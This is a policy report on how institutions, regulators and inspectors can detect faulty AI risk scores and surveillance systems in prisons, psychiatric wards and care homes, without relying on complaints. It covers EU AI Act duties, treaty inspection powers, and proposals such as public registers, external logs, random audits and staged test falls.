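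Footage from ordinary cameras in schools can go unused. At Whitefield, a special school in London, cameras recorded staff mistreating pupils in padded rooms between 2014 and 2017. The BBC reported that the recordings stayed on memory sticks until new managers found them in 2021.

### Who found the mistakes

| Problem | How it came to light | Could the subject have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Securus recorded calls to lawyers | A hack, then audits and lawsuits | Occasionally, if a recording turned up in a court case |
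| Suffolk jail circulated a report on a call about COVID-19 | Journalists' records request | Very unlikely |
| RisCanvi gave low ratings to prisoners who became violent | One of its creators compared ratings with incidents | No; it takes many prisoners' records |
| RisCanvi underestimated self-harm among women and young people | An audit with ministry data | No, for the same reason |
| Staff copied mistakes between OASys reports | Prisoners told a charity's advice service | Yes, by reading the report |
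| TIGER ignores rehabilitation | Prisoners' accounts and journalism | Partly; prisoners knew their result but not the calculation |
| Gaggle flagged innocent photographs | Pupils produced their own copies | Yes |
| Gaggle flagged homework | Journalists' records request | Only pupils whom staff spoke to about it |

The people who found mistakes themselves had seen the result and had something to compare it with. The photography pupils had copies of their pictures, and a prisoner reading an OASys report can compare it with what he knows of his own life. The man who phoned his father knew what he had said, but he had no reason to suspect that a dozen people were reading about it.

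Underestimated risks are especially hard for the person assessed to notice. If RisCanvi wrongly rates a young woman as unlikely to harm herself, she may get less help, and she cannot tell from her own case that the system underestimates this risk for women in general. Someone would need a large set of records to find that out.

Prisons have a good reason to keep some results secret, since telling a prisoner that a call was flagged could ruin a smuggling investigation. That reason does not apply to the English violence estimate, which uses only a prisoner's age, time in custody and record of assaults. HMPPS could give each prisoner the estimate and its eight inputs. A prisoner whose record included an assault he had nothing to do with would then have a good chance of noticing the error.

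## Legal texts: which rights and duties exist and who can set them in motion

The law can protect people who do not know about a score or a camera log by requiring the institution, the vendor or an outside body to act without waiting for them to ask. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind, but its main duties on institutions do not apply yet.

### What the AI Act covers, and from when

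The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III lists their purpose, such as assessing how likely someone is to reoffend. Others qualify because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are meant to help vendors and operators decide whether a system is high-risk.

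Annex III of the EU AI Act lists reoffending scores as high-risk. A camera that measures a psychiatric patient's pulse will probably be high-risk as a medical device. A care home's fall detector may not be high-risk on either ground, since Annex III does not mention monitoring residents and the vendor may not sell it as a medical device.

Three protections in the AI Act apply only to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III: the duty to tell people about a system, the assessment of its impact on their rights, and the right to an explanation. A patient whose bedroom camera counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device gets none of them, though data protection law may give her similar rights.

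Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Operators' duties to inform people, keep logs and assess impacts will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The high-risk rules for medical devices and similar products will start on 2 August 2028.

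The amendment did not postpone the articles on incident reports, complaints, explanations and access for rights bodies, which are in a different chapter. But the duty to report incidents and the right to an explanation apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the article that defines "high-risk". Until December 2027, an institution could argue that neither applies to it.

If a system is on the market before the duties start, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Catalonia's prisons already use RisCanvi, so they have until then if it counts as AI under the Act and its design doesn't change significantly. The 2030 deadline applies only to systems that were on the market before the duties start, although the law firm Cooley lists it for public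 authorities' high-risk systems in general.

The deadline depends on when the vendor first sold the model, so a prison could buy an unchanged 2026 model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Systems intended only for private operators have no final deadline. Vendors therefore have a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer.

### Informing people and assessing the impact

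Operators that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used on them, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they should also explain the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. This notice may be the Act's most useful protection for subjects because they are meant to receive it without asking.

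For law enforcement uses, a 2016 directive on criminal-justice data applies instead. It requires authorities to make general information available, such as why they process data and how to complain, but lets countries restrict more specific information to protect investigations or public security. A prison, which counts as a law enforcement authority, might therefore be able to comply by posting a notice on a website that its prisoners cannot open. A notice is also little help to someone with advanced dementia unless a relative or advocate gets it too, and the Act does not require that.

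Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, must also assess an Annex III system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and to describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

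Prisons must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. But the operator assesses itself, does not need the regulator's approval and does not have to consult the people affected. In similar cases it can also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine whether such assessments adequately protect vulnerable people. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the duty is a minimum and that countries can demand more rigorous scrutiny. If that is right, a government could require prisons to consult prisoners first.

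Public authorities must also register their use of Annex III systems in an EU database. An advocate could search it to find out which of these systems a public institution uses, but law enforcement entries go in a section closed to the public.

Operators must keep a system's logs for at least six months. That may be long enough for an inspector, but a prisoner who discovers a mistake a year later may find that the logs have been deleted.

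### Incidents, complaints and explanations

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) defines a "serious incident" to include a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the vendor to report such an incident to the regulator within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone has died. If the incident involves a breach of rights, the regulator passes the report to public bodies that protect those rights. For medical devices, the article requires vendors to report only breaches of rights, because device law has its own rules on deaths and injuries.

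The subject does not have to complain, but somebody has to recognise the incident. That will usually be the operator, who must then tell the vendor. Staff are likely to notice if a patient dies after an alert fails, but much less likely to notice a wrong score. Law enforcement operators also do not have to share sensitive operational data.

Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the regulator, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. This right is unusually broad, so a daughter, a charity or a worried nurse could complain about a system used on a man who cannot speak, without being his legal representative. But the regulator only has to take the complaint into account in its work and follow its own procedures, and Article 85 does not guarantee the man a decision on his case.

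The right to an explanation is much narrower. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives it to a person affected by a decision based on an Annex III system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The operator must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless national or EU law makes an exception. A prisoner refused a transfer because of a score could use this right if he knew about the score. The right is less useful when the system underestimates a risk, because the prisoner may never find out.

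Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get documents about AI systems. Springlex's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* gives the article's original version, which let these bodies request documentation on Annex III systems and required them to inform the regulator. Under the 2026 amendment, they request it through the regulator, which must obtain it from the vendor or operator if necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly.

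If the documents are not enough to tell whether there has been a breach, a rights body can ask the regulator to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. These tests could reveal faulty scores that no prisoner knows about. National preventive mechanisms, the independent bodies that visit places of detention, do not automatically qualify to request tests, although they seem well suited to doing so. The article covers bodies that supervise or enforce rights under EU law, and the mandate of these mechanisms comes from a United Nations treaty.

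### Emotions in schools and prisons

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A residential school therefore cannot use cameras to score how bored its pupils look. A vendor that claimed to detect suicidal distress might be able to rely on the safety exception.

The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not cover software that scans what pupils type. The Act's recitals also exclude physical states such as pain, so pain-recognition apps fall outside the ban.

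Prisons, psychiatric wards and care homes are not on the list of settings where inferring emotions is banned, but they are workplaces for their staff. Unless a medical or safety reason applied, a camera that inferred emotions would be illegal when used on prison officers but only classed as high-risk when used on prisoners.

### The Council of Europe's rules for prisons

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) deals specifically with AI in prisons and probation. It is not binding but is addressed to all 46 member states, including the United Kingdom. It calls for independent evaluators to examine systems regularly, including for unintended outcomes, and for procedures to monitor and prevent harm. It also says that professionals should make the decisions based on a risk assessment, which would rule out an automatic cutoff like Louisiana's for parole.

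The Council of Europe's recommendation calls for human review and an effective complaint mechanism where a decision based on AI affects the human rights of "potential users". The *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024), a commentary prepared before the recommendation was adopted, defines users as anyone who uses the technology or may be affected by it. That includes prisoners, relatives, visitors and lawyers, not only the prison officers the word would ordinarily mean. The recommendation itself is less consistent, counting people affected by AI as users in one passage but listing "their users and those affected by their use" separately in another.

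The broad definition matters because users should also be able to understand the basics of how AI works and what it is for. The commentary adds that prisoners should know when AI is involved in monitoring them or making decisions about them, and should see the system's recommendations. Commercial secrecy should not prevent public scrutiny.

According to the commentary, ordinary cells should have no AI-driven surveillance unless there is an acute danger of self-harm or violence. Many English hospitals have given their patients less privacy than that. The commentary also doubts that consent can normally justify processing prisoners' data, because prisons have so much power over them. A prison could still let prisoners switch a system off, but it would need a justification other than their consent to use it.

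The recommendation calls for consulting prison and probation services about what they need from security technology, but has no equivalent rule for consulting prisoners. Klarin, Puolakka and Miró Llinares (2023) prepared an earlier version, *Draft Committee of Ministers Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)XX*. Two of them worked for prison services, in Sweden and Finland, and the third was a criminology professor. Their practical knowledge was surely useful, but none of them was there to represent prisoners.

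### What treaty visitors can demand to see

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture dates from 2002 and does not mention algorithms. Article 20 gives national preventive mechanisms access to "all information referring to the treatment" of detained people and to their conditions of detention.

On a natural reading, information about treatment includes many AI records. A score that helps decide which cell a prisoner gets is information about his treatment, just like a handwritten assessment. Logs of when staff answered or muted a bedroom alert also record how they treated a patient. A visitor should be able to see these records without waiting for a complaint.

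The software itself is a harder case because source code and test results describe a product rather than a particular person's treatment, and the vendor may hold them in another country. A visitor could argue that nobody can assess the treatment without knowing how the score works. The vendor could reply that the treaty binds governments, not companies. A purchase contract that gives visitors access to logs, settings and test results would avoid this dispute.

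Under its treaty, the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture can ask a government for information that the committee needs for its work and that is "available to" the government. A government may not have a vendor's logs, so its contract with the vendor is even more important.

The protocol covers public and private places that people cannot leave at will, where a public authority has ordered their detention, consented to it or acquiesced in it. This clearly includes prisons and wards for detained patients. Care homes and residential schools are less certain, and countries differ on how many of them their visitors cover.

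### Support instead of substituted decisions

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities addresses who decides for someone whom others consider unable to decide. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires countries to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted this as requiring countries to replace decisions made on a person's behalf with decisions the person makes with support. The committee said that if real efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, rather than on what they think is best.

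Staff at South London and Maudsley made a best-interests decision to monitor Patient A throughout the unit where she lived alone. Under the committee's approach, they would have had to ask what she wanted, using pictures or a trusted supporter if necessary. If she regularly covered the camera, they would have had to treat that as evidence of her wishes as well as a safety problem.

Not every government accepts this interpretation. Australia and Canada declared when they joined that they understand the convention to allow substituted decisions in some circumstances. One reasonable argument for keeping such decisions as a last resort is that nobody may know what a heavily sedated stranger would want. Another is that supporters can mistake their own wishes for the person's, as the helpers in facilitated communication did.

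Article 12 relies on somebody offering support. Article 16 requires independent authorities to monitor facilities and programmes for disabled people to prevent exploitation, violence and abuse, and this duty does not depend on the individual. The article does not mention AI, but monitoring could hardly be effective if it ignored a system that watches residents all night. The United Kingdom and the EU have joined the convention, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

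### Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its data protection law lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A prison can avoid that rule by having an officer make the final decision, provided the officer really considers it. Central government departments are also expected to publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools, as HMPPS did for its violence estimator. NHS trusts are not under the same requirement, so patients with cameras in their bedrooms rely more on guidance from the CQC and NHS England.

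Patients and relatives can use the Yellow Card scheme to report a faulty medical device to the regulator, the MHRA, without going through the hospital. The scheme is less suitable for software that the vendor has not registered as a device, such as the part of Oxevision that raises alerts.

In 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. The commission made its recommendations in September 2026, but they create no rights for patients until the authorities act on them. A healthcare commission also cannot settle how prisons should use risk scores.

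The United States has no general federal AI law. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it and give people a way to seek human review where appropriate. These instructions cover the federal Bureau of Prisons but not state prisons and local jails, which hold about nine in ten American prisoners. Prisoners must also exhaust the prison's own complaints process before suing in federal court.

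A 1980 law lets the US Attorney General investigate and sue over patterns of serious rights violations in prisons, psychiatric hospitals and nursing homes run by state or local governments. No prisoner or resident has to complain first. An investigation could include AI, but the Attorney General decides whether to open one.

### Who can start each safeguard

| Safeguard | Who sets it in motion | Could a detained or non-speaking person do it? | Status |
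|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: telling people | Operator | No need, but prisons may withhold details and some people will not understand the notice | From December 2027 |
| AI Act: impact assessment | Operator | No, and they have no right to be consulted | From December 2027 |
| AI Act: incident report | Vendor, usually after the operator notices | Only by getting staff or the vendor to act | Since August 2026, but effect disputable until December 2027 |
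| AI Act: complaint | Anyone with grounds | A detained person could if aware of the system; others can act for someone who does not speak | Since August 2026 |
| AI Act: explanation | Subject | Only if they know about the decision; a non-speaking person would need a representative | Since August 2026, but effect disputable until December 2027 |
| AI Act: documents for rights bodies | Public rights body | No need | Since August 2026 |
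| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions | Applies automatically | No need, but it protects only pupils and workers | Since February 2025 |
| Council of Europe: independent evaluation | Prison or probation service | No | Not binding |
| Council of Europe: human review | Prisoner or other affected person | Yes, if told about the decision and able to complain | Not binding |
| Torture protocol: visits and information | National preventive mechanism | No need | Binding on countries that joined |
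| Disability Convention: supported decisions | Whoever provides support | Only if somebody offers suitable support | Binding on countries that joined |
| Disability Convention: monitoring of facilities | Independent authority | No need | Binding on countries that joined |

A subject's right to demand an explanation and a rights body's power to obtain documents may both apply to the same wrong score. The rights body can compare many people's records, but it has to choose to look. A subject who knows about a score may have a much stronger reason to question it.

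### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have published a decision applying the AI Act to a closed institution. The Act's main duties do not yet apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed countries' progress after the 2026 amendment and found that several had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

Older data protection law has already had some effect, without new AI legislation. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor, then about €19,000, because one of its schools had used facial recognition to register 22 pupils' attendance. The school had obtained consent, but the authority found it invalid because pupils depend on their school. The following year the authority fined another municipality the same amount for filming a disabled resident in the bedroom of a care home.

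Treaty inspectors have had trouble even getting into buildings. In October 2022, the UN subcommittee that makes visits under the torture protocol suspended its tour of Australia after authorities kept it out of several places of detention. It also complained that it had not received all the documents it had asked for. Four months later, it cancelled the rest of the visit.

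## Proposals for overseeing AI without waiting for complaints

Most legal safeguards depend on a subject, a member of staff or a regulator deciding to act. Another approach is to schedule checks in advance, so that they happen whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Researchers and campaigners have proposed some such checks for prisons and hospitals, and airports and health insurers already use others. None appears to have been properly tested on AI in a closed institution, so the best evidence comes from the nearest precedents.

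### A public register of systems

A public register could give inspectors the list of installed systems that they need, and let advocates and families see it too.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three releases of the US government's AI register, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies have to answer questions about monitoring and appeals only for systems they classify as "high-impact". The researchers traced 272 systems that agencies had said in 2024 affected people's rights or safety. A year later, 44 were no longer in the top category, and agencies mostly gave no reason or a stock sentence.

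Two Justice Department offices listed PATTERN, which scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not.

Other registers record less about what happens when a system goes wrong. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Only the American and Dutch registers had questions about risks. Only the American register had a question about appeals, but it was on average only 55 percent complete. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the 409 systems on Canada's register, questions whether such registers create accountability or "merely institutionalize its appearance".

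Australia requires many federal bodies to publish a statement about their use of AI, but the policy sets no penalty for ignoring it. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, could not find a statement for 30 bodies that may fall under the rule. Of the 110 statements they found, 14 did not address human oversight and 19 repeated or paraphrased the government's standard without adding much.

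Britain's register is mandatory for central government and covers the prison service but not private care homes. It had 125 records when the OECD's website published *Designing transparency for government AI*. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service analysed how well the records increase public understanding and trust. For closed institutions, it would be more useful to find out whether inspectors and advocates discover systems through the records.

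A better register would have a regulator classify each system's risk. It would also give each system a permanent number and keep old versions of its entry, as Das and colleagues recommend, so that an advocate could see when a prison had changed its answers. Public buyers could refuse to pay for any system without a complete entry.

### Testing and consent before use

Eiger and colleagues want independent bodies, regulators and affected communities to evaluate prison technology. They argue that evaluators need access to the technology itself, not "cherry picked demos" and redacted contracts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets a good precedent by testing face recognition software that vendors submit. In 2019 it found that many programs wrongly matched people from some demographic groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others.

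Laboratory tests can miss problems that appear in a real building, such as the crouching care workers who set off South Australia's fall detector. A short trial in a few rooms should therefore follow. Someone other than the vendor and the buyer should judge the results, because a buyer who will get a discount for expanding has a reason to favour the pilot. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys called its 2019 pilot of Oxevision a "trial-to-scale", according to a business case shown to the Lampard Inquiry (2026), and the price per ward was due to fall if the trust expanded.

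Vendors can also change their software after a test. Eiger and colleagues cite research suggesting that a critical audit may lead a company to make its models harder to audit. The purchase contract should therefore guarantee testers access to later versions.

Once a system passes, the institution could offer it on an opt-in basis. It could also borrow from opt-out advocacy: when staff try to turn on a bedroom camera, the software could automatically notify an advocate and keep the camera off until the advocate has visited. A hospital would need an exception for emergencies, perhaps for 72 hours. The likely problem is that staff would use it routinely because advocates are too busy to come. Consent cannot justify a useless system. A critic quoted by Novara Media says that "consent is not a cure-all", because patients can only consent meaningfully to something clinically justified and properly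 explained.

### Logs held outside the institution

The software could send an outside body a copy of its log as events happen, including each alert, how staff responded and any change of settings. If a prison lost its copy, the outside body would still have one. The software could also send a signal every few minutes to show it is running, so a gap would reveal a shutdown.

The daily payroll records that American nursing homes submit are the nearest precedent. But collecting logs achieves little if nobody reads them, as Muckamore's unwatched footage showed. The outside body therefore needs inspectors who can open the logs without asking the institution, and a manageable way to choose which logs to read.

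### What 150 random days can reveal

Auditors can learn a lot from a fairly small random sample. A 60-bed care home has 60 × 365 = 21,900 resident-days a year, where one resident-day means one resident's care on one day. Suppose that 2 percent of them contain a harmful error, such as a missed fall or an unanswered alert. The chance that a random day contains no such error is 0.98. The chance that 150 random days all contain none is 0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 5 percent, so the audit has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The general formula is:

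Chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of days)

If auditors find nothing, the true rate is probably below 2 percent, since an audit would usually find something if the rate were higher. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of days (3 / 150 = 2 percent).

| Share of resident-days with a harmful error | Such days a year in a 60-bed home | Random days needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
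|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2,190 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,095 | 59 |
| 2% | 438 | 149 |
| 1% | 219 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 2,995 |

An audit that finds no harmful errors in 150 days therefore gives limited reassurance, because the true rate could still be just below 2 percent, which would mean more than one harmful error a day in this home. The audit is much better at finding common problems than rare ones, such as an assault that happens once a month.

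The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding one falls from 95 to 78 percent, and finding none suggests only that the error rate is below about 4 percent. Auditors should therefore compare the log with hospital records and speak to the resident where possible, instead of just checking that staff filled in the forms. The Prison Reform Trust's *Response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights’ inquiry* (2025) similarly criticises scrutiny of risk work in prisons for focusing too much on whether a process "was done" and too little on how.

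Auditors must sample days of notes from all residents. If the detector in one woman's room is broken all year, a random sample of 150 days has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of her days. If auditors save time by reading 30 days of notes for each of five residents, the chance of including her falls to about 8 percent.

The American Medicare programme has randomly audited payment claims for years. It selects tens of thousands annually and asks hospitals and doctors for the supporting records. If they send nothing, the claim counts as improper. Care homes and prisons should face the same rule, since otherwise they could improve their results by losing records. The Lampard Inquiry in Essex offers a narrower precedent, having published an assurance review of consent for Oxevision.

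### Staged test events

Staged tests can reveal the kind of missed fall that leaves no trace in a log, because the tester knows when the fall happened and whether an alert should have followed. Airport security also uses staged tests, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and sending undercover testers through checkpoints with fake weapons. In 2015 American news organisations reported that federal testers had got past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a problem that a count of confiscated weapons would not have revealed.

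In a care home, a tester could feed a recording of a fall into the software to see whether staff respond. Having someone lie on the bedroom floor would also test the sensor. Staff may guess that an alert from an empty room is a test, but a fake alert from an occupied room may wake the resident. The tester could, with permission, use a bedroom while its occupant is at lunch, and use recordings for some of the tests at night.

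Risk scores need a different test. An inspector could give prison staff a fictional prisoner's file with an obvious mistake and see whether they question the score. On psychiatric wards, testers should not act out self-harm, which could badly frighten patients.

### Incident reports and former subjects

Nurses and officers will see failures that scheduled checks miss. American pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976 and that receives many thousands of reports a year. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. But a care worker, unlike a pilot, does not share the danger and may be blamed for the failure.

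A legal duty to report is not enough, since American nursing homes had one and still left falls unreported. Staff should be able to report directly to the regulator, and vendors should have to tell every institution that uses a faulty version of their system about the fault. British law lets workers claim compensation if an employer punishes them for whistleblowing, but they may have lost their job by then. Random audits could protect them better. If a nurse reports a muted alarm, the regulator can include that day in its next sample, and the manager cannot tell that anyone spoke up. Auditors would have to leave the added day out when they calculate the error rate, because they did not choose it at random.

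People who have left can also speak more freely than those still inside. A panel of former patients or prisoners could help decide what testers look for and have the right to request an audit. The nearest precedent is the CQC's experts by experience. A panel fails if managers choose agreeable members or ignore its advice, so the regulator should choose the members and publish its replies to their advice. It should also pay them, given how much unpaid work Stop Oxevision's members have done. Few permanent residents of care homes move out, so a care home panel would need relatives, people who had a short stay, and residents of other homes.

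### Expiry dates and the power to switch off

An expiry date turns a system off unless somebody decides again to keep it. The London trust NELFT came close to testing this by accident with Oxevision, which it ordered in 2021 for 36 months and later extended by six. When the trust considered renewing for another four years in 2025, its managers asked for a review, which recommended ending use in bedrooms, according to the Lampard Inquiry. The trust had put the system in eight more wards the year before, so an earlier deadline might have saved money and protected privacy.

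Renewal can easily become a formality. The British Parliament passed temporary anti-terrorism powers in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing them until a permanent law took over in 2000. To make refusing renewal realistic, a hospital should plan before the expiry date how it would manage without the system, and the operator should have to show that the system is still worth using.

Some problems need action before an expiry date. According to NSUN, the chief inspector of prisons said in a 2023 report that routine use of Oxevision was "intrusive and unnecessary". But prison inspectors cannot order anyone to stop using a system. The ICO can, if an organisation breaks data protection law. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to monitor staff attendance. It said employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse because of the imbalance of power,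 an argument that applies even more strongly to prisoners.

An outside body with the power to stop a system would need wider grounds for doing so than data protection, such as unreliable alerts. It might hesitate to stop a system that a ward had come to depend on, which is another reason to require a plan for working without it. It could also have milder options, such as turning off the video but keeping the alerts. For risk scores, the Prison Reform Trust wants a full review of the decision whenever the arbiter it proposes has inaccurate data removed.

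| Proposal | Nearest tested precedent | Likely failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | National AI registers | Blank answers and convenient classifications | Staff to write and check entries |
| Independent testing | US face recognition tests | Results do not carry over to a real ward or a new version | Specialists, and delay |
| Opt-in with an advocate | England's opt-out advocacy | Emergency exceptions become routine | Advocates' time |
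| Logs held outside | Nursing homes' payroll records | Nobody reads them | Secure storage |
| Random case audits | Medicare's sample of claims | Auditors trust inaccurate notes | About 50 hours for 150 days, at 20 minutes each |
| Staged test events | Airport security tests | Staff recognise the tests | Testers' visits and staff time |
| Incident reports | NASA's system for pilots | Fear of blame | Investigators |
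| Former subjects' panel | CQC's experts by experience | Managers ignore the advice | Fees, travel and support |
| Expiry date | NELFT's contract renewal | Renewal becomes a formality | A new review each time |
| Outside power to switch off | ICO order against Serco Leisure | The regulator hesitates | Extra staff while the system is off |

### A 60-bed care home with fall detection

Suppose a 60-bed home wants to put radar fall detectors in its bedrooms. After a trial in six rooms, 45 residents or their lawful representatives agree to have one and 15 decline. Staff keep checking those 15 in person at night.

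| What | Who checks it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry, software version and settings | The manager submits them; the regulator checks them | Before use and after every change |
| Each resident's choice | Independent advocate | Before use, then every six months |
| Log of alerts, responses and shutdowns | Outside body receives it automatically; inspectors can open it | Continuously |
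| 30 staged falls | Visiting tester | At random times through the year, including nights |
| 150 random resident-days, from all 60 residents | Regulator's auditors | Spread over the year |
| Hospital and ambulance records of falls | Regulator's auditors | Every three months |
| Whether to continue | The regulator decides, after hearing from the manager and the panel | Every 12 months, with "off" as the default |

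The audit includes the 15 residents without a detector because staff may neglect them while answering alerts from everyone else. Thirty staged falls give a 96 percent chance of exposing a failure that affects one fall in ten.

A resident can have the detector in their room turned off at any time. The nurse in charge can turn off the whole system if it is causing danger, and must tell the regulator the same day. The regulator can stop the system in this home or in every home with the same version, and only the regulator can lift that order. Whenever a detector is turned off, staff go back to checking that resident in person.

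Suppose a software update in March makes the detectors miss one fall in three. Staff are pleased to get fewer false alerts, and the residents who fall do not know that an alert should have sounded. The log shows that the version changed and that alerts dropped from 20 a day to 8, which could mean fewer false alerts, more missed falls, or both. At 30 tests a year, the tester stages about five falls in two months, with an 87 percent chance that the software misses at least one. After a miss, the tester repeats the test in another room, confirms the fault and calls the regulator. The regulator orders the vendor to restore the old version and uses the register to find the other homes that installed the update.

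The checks are fairly cheap for one home, at £10,750 a year, or about £3.45 per resident per week. That covers 215 hours of work at £50 an hour, including the audit. It assumes that each staged fall takes an hour and a half with travel, that each resident's two yearly meetings with an advocate take 45 minutes each, and that the quarterly comparisons and annual renewal take 30 hours.

Finding the people would be harder, since the same programme would need about 650 full-time staff to cover 5,000 homes. A regulator could keep the logs, the advocates and the comparison with hospital records in every home, but carry out the staged falls and full audits in only a random tenth of homes each year. It would then have good information about the product but less about any particular home.

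### AI that helps inspectors

Inspectors could use AI themselves. Current language models can read a year of care notes far faster than a person, and might flag similar bruises among several residents on one corridor. Inspectors could also use them to compare incident forms from hundreds of institutions and help decide which to visit first.

The CQC's older "Intelligent Monitoring" tool combined about 150 indicators to direct inspectors to hospitals at risk of poor care. Alex Griffiths and colleagues found that its scores did not predict the ratings that inspectors later gave. Modern AI can use much richer information, including free text, but it would still learn from records that staff write and from ratings that have failed to reflect serious abuse.

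Suppose abuse is happening in 20 of 1,000 homes, and software flags 100 homes that include 10 of the 20. An inspector who visits a flagged home is five times as likely to be in a home with abuse as one who picks a home at random. But the other 10 abusive homes are among the 900 that the software did not flag. If inspectors visited only flagged homes, they would never discover those mistakes, and the next version would be trained to classify such homes as safe. Inspectors should therefore keep a fixed share of visits, perhaps a fifth, for homes chosen at random from the unflagged ones.

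The inspectorate's AI should meet the same conditions as the care home's. It should appear on the register, pass an independent test on cases it has not seen, keep a log that outsiders can audit, and expire unless someone decides to renew it. Inspectors promise people private conversations, so they should not send recordings of those conversations to an outside vendor without the person's agreement, even if the software would save hours of typing.

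### More records, captured auditors and uses nobody should allow

Overseeing a system can add to the surveillance. A fall detector's log may show when a man gets out of bed and how long he spends in the bathroom, and giving an outside body a copy creates another place it could leak from. Logs should record mainly what the software and staff did, and contain no images. The outside body could delete details of movements after 30 days, except for a random sample of days and any day with a reported incident. Prisons would have to keep risk scores for longer so that prisoners could still challenge them. These limits would reduce the intrusion but not remove it, and some residents may reasonably prefer no detector to a well-audited one.

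Auditors may also go easy on the institutions that pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. A regulator could copy all three measures. However, it is easier to remeasure smoke than to recheck how a care home treated a resident in the past, so auditors of care homes would have more room to make judgements that favour the home.

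The most serious objection is that some uses are wrong however well they are overseen. Eiger and colleagues argue that the most effective way to prevent harm from some prison technologies is not to use them, and that superficial audits can help institutions "ethics wash" their products. Automatically barring a prisoner from parole, regardless of what he has done to change, would be unfair even if the system kept a perfect log. Filming a patient in her bedroom against her will would be unjustified if she could be safe without it, even with a 95 percent chance of finding errors. Regulators should decide whether to allow a use before they discuss how to audit it.

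Supporters of AI can reply that refusing it also leaves unseen harm in place. The harm at Whorlton Hall happened without AI, and a care home without detectors may leave a woman on the floor until the morning check. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present situation is safe, but it is weaker when there are other ways to reduce the harm, such as an extra night worker. The Prison Reform Trust points out that well-established evidence already shows how to make prisons safer without new algorithms to predict risk. A fair comparison would be between the AI system and the best alternative the same money could buy. An institution that refuses AI can still have random audits, comparisons with hospital records and unpredictable visits.
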